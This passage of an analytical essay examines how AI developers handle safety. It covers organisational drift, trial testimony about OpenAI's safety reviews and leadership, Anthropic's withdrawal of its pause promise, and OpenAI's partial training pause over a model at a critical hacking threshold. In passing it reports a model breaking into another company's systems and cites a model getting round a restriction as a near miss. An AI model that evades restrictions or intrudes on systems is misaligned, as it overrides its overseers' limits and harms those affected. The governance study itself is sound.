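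AI companies separate safety teams, product teams and senior managers in much the same way. Barkett and colleagues argue that warnings get lost between these groups, and cite safety researchers who left OpenAI and other developers saying that the companies put products ahead of safety. But people who resign over this have often told their managers why. If the managers heard a warning and rejected it, the cause was a conflict of values, not structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues also write that testers' findings "may" lack the authority to change a decision, citing two 2022 papers on testing methods.

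The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. When Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing fitted larger engines to its old 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. To correct the altered plane's handling, Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave this software more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed. Citing a congressional investigation, Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

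Weak independent oversight is the mechanism with the best-documented parallel in AI. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed, as their published frameworks show. The FAA had authority over Boeing and handed much of it back, whereas AI developers started out with no equivalent regulator, so "erosion" does not describe their case well. Some developers are now giving outside evaluators access, which is a move towards more independent oversight.

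### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers have studied high reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Their standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations work, describe five habits that such organisations share:

- They look for failures, and treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, not as proof that the system works.
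- They distrust simple explanations and broad categories. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA had classed damage from falling foam as a familiar maintenance problem.
- They pay close attention to what is happening on the ground, even when it doesn't match the plan.
- They practise recovering from surprises, and keep people and money in reserve for this.
- In a crisis, they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

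Thiokol's managers did the opposite of the last one when they reached their final decision without the engineers who knew the joints best.

An AI developer would need habits like these to carry out one common plan for building very capable AI safely. Under this plan, the company trains a slightly stronger model, checks that it is safe to run, uses it to help with alignment research, and only then trains the next. Much of the debate about the plan is about the technical question of whether weaker models can help align stronger ones. But the company must also be able to stop at any step, perhaps for a long time, and this is hard for ordinary reasons. The signs of danger may be subtle, and a manager who notices them has to abandon work that colleagues care about. Engineers with nothing to do will worry about their jobs, or find work that makes the next model more capable. Those who think the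 pause is foolish can leave and continue at a competitor. Some will be used to getting around safety rules because they have met pointless ones before.

A company could adopt some remedies quickly. In some industries any worker may stop a job that looks unsafe, and an AI developer could let its staff stop the internal use of a model in the same way. It could collect reports of near misses, such as a model getting round a restriction without doing any harm, and require someone to investigate each one. It could also decide in advance what its engineers will work on during a pause and promise that they will keep their jobs. None of these measures requires new research, and most would cost the company little until someone stops work.

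Changing what thousands of employees take for granted can take years. Some American hospitals set out to become high reliability organisations in about 2007, and one hospital group in Iowa, Genesis Health System, reported a fall in serious safety events over roughly eight years. AI companies release new models every few months. They are also always building something they have not run before, whereas the crew of an aircraft carrier repeats the same landing thousands of times and knows what a normal one looks like. Makers of computer chips and self-driving cars may be better examples for AI developers, because they also build new systems in which a missed fault is very expensive. Many of them have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose only job is to find faults. A self-driving car company may also start on a few streets in good weather and expand only as it gathers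 evidence that its cars are safe.

High reliability organisations also tend to have strict regulators. An AI company that voluntarily copied these organisations' habits would have to keep them up while its competitors did not.

### How far the comparison holds

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happened because each had ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. This matters because the mechanisms may also be common in companies that avoid disaster. Suppose that one company in ten will eventually have a catastrophic accident, and that 90% of those companies show the four mechanisms beforehand. If 80% of the other companies show them too, finding the mechanisms in a company raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe there only from 10%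 to about 11%. If just 20% of the other companies show them, the estimate rises to about 33%.

Nobody has measured these shares, but the mechanisms seem to be common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, including health care and rail. They take this as a reason to expect normalization in AI, but it also suggests that many organisations with these mechanisms never have a disaster. Vaughan describes the conditions behind structural secrecy as common to all organisations.

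Diane Vaughan's theory of the Challenger disaster has led to one successful prediction. In 1996 she warned that NASA was under the same budget pressure as before Challenger and that its system would produce another accident. Columbia broke up seven years later, with different people in charge. This is good evidence that such causes can persist within one organisation, but weaker evidence that they carry over to a software company.

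Deviance is also harder to define in AI. Thiokol's engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, so they could measure how far they had moved from that expectation. AI companies are young, and nobody has agreed how much strange behaviour in a model is too much. Barkett and colleagues admit that the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behaviour is often unclear in AI. They think this increases the danger, because risky practices can become standard without anyone noticing a change. They may be right, but the lack of a clear line also makes their claim very hard to disprove.

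The people in charge also differ in how they see the risk. NASA's managers believed that Challenger was safe to launch. The heads of several AI companies say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic has told investors so in writing. Executives who say this and continue are knowingly taking a risk, whether for profit or because they think a rival would do worse. The race models probably describe them better than Vaughan's theory does. Normalization is more plausible lower in the company, where a team has to decide whether one odd test result justifies a week's delay. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were. They argue that awareness alone doesn't prevent drift, but grant that this is easier to assert than to verify.

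Barkett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Researchers could collect every revision of the developers' safety frameworks and record whether each made the rules looser or stricter, and what had happened just before. Revisions should follow new evidence about safety if companies are learning, but loosen the rules after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if companies are normalizing risk. The timing may reveal little about which is happening, because developers now launch models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's release. The proposal therefore also includes comparing former employees' accounts and giving more weight to points on which several of them agree independently.

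## Sworn testimony and court records from OpenAI

The best-documented view into an AI developer comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury in Oakland, California, heard in April and May 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and it now competes with his own AI company, xAI. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. The jury decided that he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether he was right. But by then lawyers had obtained emails, text messages and private notes, and had questioned former managers and directors under oath. These records let us compare several insiders' accounts of the same events, as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

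### The founders' dispute over money and control

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounts OpenAI's early years in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), which sent the case to trial. Musk, Altman, Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI and agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk gave about $38 million. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would ever cover the cost of building AGI and began to discuss a for-profit company.

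OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would control a proposed for-profit company. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a plan to give Musk a majority stake and four of the twelve board seats, with one seat for each of the other founders. Musk told the jury that he had expected his majority to shrink quickly. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk would not put this in a contract. In September 2017 Musk told the others either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

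Brockman kept a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained. That September he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In November he wrote that he and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that they could not call themselves committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Yet until January 2018 he kept telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

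The judge thought a jury could take the journal as a sign that Brockman had meant to deceive Musk, but she did not find that he had. At that stage of a case, a judge has to interpret the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces more of the journal. Right after the sentence about a lie, Brockman drafted a different statement for Musk, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise, so he may have been working out what he could honestly say. OpenAI adds that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a b-corp. The longer extract makes a plan to lie look less likely, but Brockman still expressed an interest in money, writing days later that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

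Musk's lawyers had also shortened one of Musk's own remarks, quoting him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes of that call, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would also be a b-corp or an ordinary company. The judge's order includes a similarly short version of the remark, so a careful reader of the order could miss that Musk was himself working on a for-profit company at the time. OpenAI also selected its own extracts and left gaps in them.

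Musk could argue that his control would protect against profit-seeking, and the other founders could argue that resisting him would protect against rule by one man. Both arguments appealed to safety and favoured the people who made them. We can't tell from the notes how much each founder believed his own argument.

Musk left the board in February 2018. A few weeks later Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. In 2019 OpenAI formed a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023. The founders had chosen a nonprofit so that the technology would not be developed for private gain, but within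 four years they needed investors' money to keep up with Google.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviews new models before their release. Witnesses at the trial described one release that went ahead before the board's review and another that nearly went ahead without it.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, described how Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the process when models became more powerful.

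Her worry resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, in which each harmless exception makes the next one easier to accept. One early release isn't enough to show that this happened at OpenAI. We would also need evidence of further exceptions, and of staff who had stopped objecting to them. The case does show a practical weakness in safety reviews, which work only if everyone who can release the model waits for them. Here that included another company, which wanted to improve its search engine.

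Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described the second case in a recorded deposition, given under oath before the trial. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, citing the New Yorker, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that the lawyer then asked, "As you understand it, was Mr. Altman telling the truth?" and Murati answered no.

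Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she then put the model through the safety board anyway. If her account is right, the review took place because one senior manager doubted what the chief executive had told her and could ask the head lawyer. A junior engineer with the same doubt might well have not pursued it.

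Murati's testimony is strong evidence of what Altman said to her but weaker evidence that he lied, because the lawyer asked about her understanding and she could not know what Kwon had told Altman in private. Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers, or heard what he hoped to hear. A written record would have settled the matter. If OpenAI had required a signed document for any exemption from safety review, as NASA did for its waivers, Murati could have asked to see it.

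Musk's lawyers made more of this incident than Murati's account supports. They called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati's account contradicts the assumption that the model was released without a review, though Schizer's answer may still apply to the false statement, if Altman made one. Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by then, at $1,500 an hour.

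OpenAI's directors also complained that they learned of important releases too late. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" because the company had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's amended complaint of November 2024 also added her and xAI as plaintiffs, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). However, OpenAI's directors had raised the ChatGPT release among their complaints about Altman in 2023, before Musk sued.

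### The dismissal and return of Altman

The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 16 November 2023 four directors used it: Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They gave little public explanation except that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Toner testified at the trial that the board fired Altman for "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than for any single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

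So the board dismissed Altman because the directors thought they could not supervise a company whose chief executive controlled what they heard, not because they wanted to stop one dangerous model. This differs from structural secrecy, in which nobody hides anything, because the directors believed Altman was misleading them. New reporting lines would not fix that if they all ran through him.

Murati and three of the four directors described Altman as dishonest, but they did not reach this view independently. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that, by some accounts, Murati had given Sutskever screenshots and other material before he wrote his 52-page memo. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had strengthened the board's own. The witnesses' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had formed the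 same view from separate dealings with Altman.

Altman returned five days after the board removed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to commercialise its technology, so the employees could have carried out the threat and continued much the same work outside the nonprofit's control.

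This gave the directors a difficult choice even if they cared only about safety. If they held firm, they might end up in charge of an almost empty organisation while its former staff built the next model at Microsoft. If they gave in, they would lose their seats, but a nonprofit board would still oversee the work. Competition also made a quick settlement more attractive. Murati urged Nadella to publicly support the team so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI.

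We can't infer from the letter, or from the number of people who signed it, what the staff thought about Altman's honesty or his handling of safety, because people had reasons to sign other than confidence in him. Once most of their colleagues said they would leave, anyone who stayed would be working for a company that might soon collapse. Employees also had money at stake, since the for-profit subsidiary promised them a share of its returns. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati's name came first on the letter, although her complaints had helped persuade the board to act.

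The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They made Murati interim chief executive, but she pressed them for a fuller justification and would not continue in the role unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner compared her to someone checking the direction of the wind who "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by telling her staff how much her own complaints had mattered.

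If Toner is right, a board that had published its evidence on the first day, with the chief technology officer's support, might have kept enough of the staff to survive. But the legal power to dismiss a chief executive was not enough by itself when the staff could leave together and the main investor wanted to employ them. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board. Campbell testified that she worried about their replacements, who lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The committee that can now halt OpenAI's releases could face similar pressure if it blocked a product that staff and investors badly wanted.

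### Safety teams and computing power

A few months before the dismissal, OpenAI had created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the AI researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to solve technical alignment for systems more capable than people before anyone built them. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. This was a large promise, because computing power is OpenAI's main expense and the company could not use the team's share to train or run products.

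Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote on Twitter that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wasn't under oath, and he did not say what share of the computing power the team had received, which outsiders cannot easily check. Still, he led the team and knew what it had asked for. If he was right, managers gave others the computing power that OpenAI's own researchers wanted for experiments on a problem the company called urgent.

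Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that only two explanations for the resignations remain: either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously, or the people who resigned were deluded. He rejects the possibility that the safety work had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could then have moved to equally prestigious jobs inside the company. He also rejects honest disagreement about the danger as an explanation, because a company that had recently called the risk existential should not have closed the safety team, whatever it had learned in ten months.

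That is a good argument about what OpenAI should have done, but it does not explain why OpenAI closed the team. Managers might have valued safety research but thought it would work better inside the teams that build the models, or they might have had little faith in this team's projects. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how much computing power and how many people OpenAI gave to safety research before and after the closure.

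Later that year, OpenAI closed another safety team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve it. The Mendocino Voice reports that she also learned then that Superalignment would close, but Salib had already written about that closure in May. OpenAI let members of the Readiness team look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without such work.

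Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money. OpenAI's lawyers had a fair point, since a laboratory also needs money to do safety research on frontier models. But the need for money does not explain why a company that had raised billions of dollars for computing power could not keep a small team to study the risks.

### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

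Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. This general denial does not explain what the lawyers told him about GPT-4 Turbo. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that, on the larger charge, he argued that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. One of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked Schizer whether it could not afford any part of its mission. Schizer answered only that it could have had more. Neither addressed whether a nonprofit with that stake can stop its own company from launching an unsafe product.

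Murati's testimony helps OpenAI in some ways. She said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she described her concerns about him as "completely management related". Her written complaints from September 2022 support that description. She told Altman that "constant panic" was causing chaos, that he kept moving people between projects, and that he thought it didn't matter how they reached a target of $100 million in revenue.

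These complaints make it harder to describe the dismissal as a fight between cautious scientists and a reckless businessman, but bad management can still be a safety problem. Rushed staff have less time to test, and a false statement about a safety review would be dangerous whether the speaker was hiding a risk or just impatient. Murati has her own interest in the matter because she co-founded another AI company.

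Press reports of the trial sometimes conflict. Bloomberg reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives, while the Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman. In 2022 she had complained to Altman that his management generated "chaos and churn", so the Khaleej Times version is probably right. If so, Bloomberg's version turns one of the most critical remarks about Altman into a criticism of Musk, who was suing him.

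According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt challenged Musk's motives in cross-examination, suggesting that he worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. Musk's own chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and created explicit images of children. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to say that OpenAI handled safety better than xAI, though only as her "speculative opinion".

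Musk's interest as a competitor affects which emails and testimony we have, though it does not make them false. His lawyers searched OpenAI's files for signs of greed and dishonesty, and had no reason to present meetings at which managers listened to a warning and delayed a launch. OpenAI had a reason to present such meetings, but its main task was to answer claims about a charity and its donor. We also know far more about OpenAI's quarrels than about those of its competitors, because Musk sued OpenAI. The trial therefore does not show that OpenAI is less safe than a developer whose private messages have never been disclosed in court.

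The jury unanimously sided with OpenAI on 18 May, after two hours. Musk had three years to bring his claims and sued in August 2024, so he was too late if he had known, or should have known, before August 2021 what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Altman had sent him the terms of the planned for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

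Both sides have since exaggerated what the verdict means. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", announced an appeal and said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, though no court has found this. OpenAI wrote that the jury had found against him "after carefully weighing all the evidence". But the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit.

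Even a ruling for Musk might have left the safety questions open. His claims concerned his donations and the promises he said he had received in return, so a jury could have decided them without deciding whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review or whether Superalignment received its computing power. The testimony on these points is still more reliable than most of what former employees tell reporters, because the witnesses could be prosecuted for lying and OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to question them. The emails, texts and journal entries are better evidence of what people thought at the time, since their authors did not expect a jury to read them. However, most of this evidence dates from 2017 to 2024, so it is of little use for understanding how OpenAI made later decisions, such as its pause in training in August 2026.

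## What happened when companies' own safety rules became costly

A developer can easily follow its own safety rules while its models stay well below the capability thresholds in its framework, but following them gets harder when a model comes close to one. Two frontier developers reached that point in 2026. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, before any model had triggered a pause. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training after one of its models had broken into another company's systems and a different model, Astra, had shown signs of reaching the highest threshold for hacking ability. Both companies had published their rules beforehand, so we can compare what they promised with what they did.

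### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not get the required protections ready before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund describe this promise in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

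The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. The second version made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered its protections, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

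After that change, whether Anthropic would pause depended on what its competitors did as well as on its own models. But the exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this for a unilateral commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the impression was easy to get and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

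Karnofsky had helped develop the general idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's original proposal also let a cautious company continue if reckless ones rushed ahead, but required it to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks tests reveal danger less clearly than the proposal assumed. His main example is Anthropic's inconclusive biology trials.

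### Where the policy worked and where it didn't

Karnofsky credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, which means tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. The policy required strong protection against people seeking help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers had to invent better filters, engineers had to fit them into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partner companies had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal, anyone who got in its way could expect an argument with senior managers. When staff later proposed changes to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

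The rule on security was less successful, partly because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the looser one without some of the measures it worked hardest on. A company can comply with a rule this vague by choosing the easier reading.

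The next level would have been far more burdensome. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

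### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Staff who assessed the risk knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

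His report of the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supports his case for removing the rule. His assurance that no call was unreasonable is weaker evidence, because he advised on the policy himself and people under pressure may not notice when it tips a close judgement. When the evidence is unclear, several answers can be reasonable, so a company could pick the convenient one every time without making an unreasonable call.

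An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that declaring a threshold costs a company 4, because it has to delay its model. If it fails to declare when the model has in fact crossed the threshold, the company loses 10 in lawsuits and lost customers, and society as a whole loses 100. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed. Staying silent costs the company 10p on average, so it declares only when

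10p > 4, which means p > 40%.

Society would want a declaration whenever 100p > 4, which means p > 4%.

At a probability of 30%, the company's expected loss from not declaring is 3, which is 1 less than it would lose by declaring. Society's expected loss if the company doesn't declare is 30. The company can end up not declaring without anyone lying. The testers might report 30% and the managers might decide that this is too low to act on. Or the testers, knowing how much the company would lose by declaring, might choose assumptions that give 30% over equally plausible ones that give 45%.

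A government could correct the incentive with a fine that raises the company's loss from wrongful silence to 100, in which case the company would declare above 4%, as society wants. A company acting alone can instead reduce the loss from declaring, which is roughly Karnofsky's remedy. Suppose a softer rule reduces that loss from 4 to 1 but prevents only half of the harm, and the company still loses 10 from wrongful silence. The company now declares above 10%. On these numbers, weakening the rule helps society when danger is doubtful but hurts it when danger is likely. At a probability of 30%, society's expected loss falls from 30 to 16, which is the loss from declaring plus half of the expected harm. At 50%, the company would have declared under the old rule too, and society would have lost only 4 from the delay, compared with an expected loss of 26 under the softer rule.

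### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, is the revision that separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The main differences from earlier versions are these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it cannot provide the next level of protection | No such promise |
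| Protections already in use | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state hackers | Anthropic's own commitment for a later level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
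| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals that do not bind the company |
| Overall risk | No regular assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models it thinks add significant risk. Each report must explain why the company decided to go ahead. If part of the reason is that a model adds little to the risk from competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor with more effective protections, if it can do so at a similar cost. It kept an official who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its main procedures.

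According to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic moved to the industry list is RAND's Security Level 4. This weakens the case for moving it, because the level that RAND called impossible at present is Level 5. For Level 4, Anthropic depends on a judgement like Karnofsky's, that it couldn't build the protection in time without slowing down. This judgement is about delay rather than impossibility, and the promise to pause was meant for cases in which safety work took longer than capability work.

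Once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to show in writing that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new policy sets a more demanding threshold for AI research, and at that threshold it only recommends that the industry make a similar argument.

Version 3.0 also dropped a reference to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to see a cyber catastrophe as unlikely. Less than six months later, hacking ability brought OpenAI's Astra up against its strictest rule. Frameworks depend on companies correctly guessing which dangers will arrive first, which supports Karnofsky's view that rigid promises about the future can be a mistake. It is also a reason to keep a general promise to stop, which would cover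 dangers nobody had listed.

### Whether honesty makes up for a broken promise

Williams and Freund think that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would make it fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company would not follow.

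Their verdict is mixed. They disliked the revision at first but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is extremely capable and it has removed a significant part of the report. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models, without falling far behind its competitors.

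Karnofsky and his critics disagree most sharply about what a pause by one company would achieve. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects outsiders would see it as crying wolf, because there might be a long period when Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low but could not yet show that it was high. He does not rule out a pause as an alarm in some future situation, but he does not want to promise one in advance.

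The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the revision as a breach of trust. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its promise to pause can't easily undo that decision. Karnofsky replies to such critics that people should judge a change on its merits, because otherwise companies will be afraid to correct mistakes. He also thinks waiting until the last moment would have been worse, since other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

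This reply does not remove the objection, because Version 3.0 could be the better policy and still leave outsiders with less reason to believe Anthropic will keep it. The Risk Reports are useful only if the company keeps publishing frank ones even when they damage its business, and its record now includes a major promise it withdrew when keeping it was about to become costly. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

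### OpenAI's rule and its exception for rivals

OpenAI adopted its safety framework in December 2023. The version in force when Astra arrived, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds: a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

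The word "specified" makes this rule easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a company can write down a standard much faster than it can build the safeguards. A separate rule requires adequate safeguards during development, but OpenAI decides what is adequate. An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

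In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety rules that applies if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change and if it stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) contrasted the new policy with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk".

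These conditions are stricter than permission to copy the least careful company, but they can still fail when several companies use them. Suppose a reckless release creates a 20% chance of a disaster, and five other developers each weaken their safeguards in response. If each adds two percentage points, each can say it has hardly changed the overall risk, even though together they have raised it from 20% to 30%.

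Other large developers also made their rules depend on what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to say that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, required Meta to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the company could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this rule might no longer apply once a rival had released a model that made the same attack possible.

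### Astra and the pause in training

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra was at the Critical threshold. It paused only the activities on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

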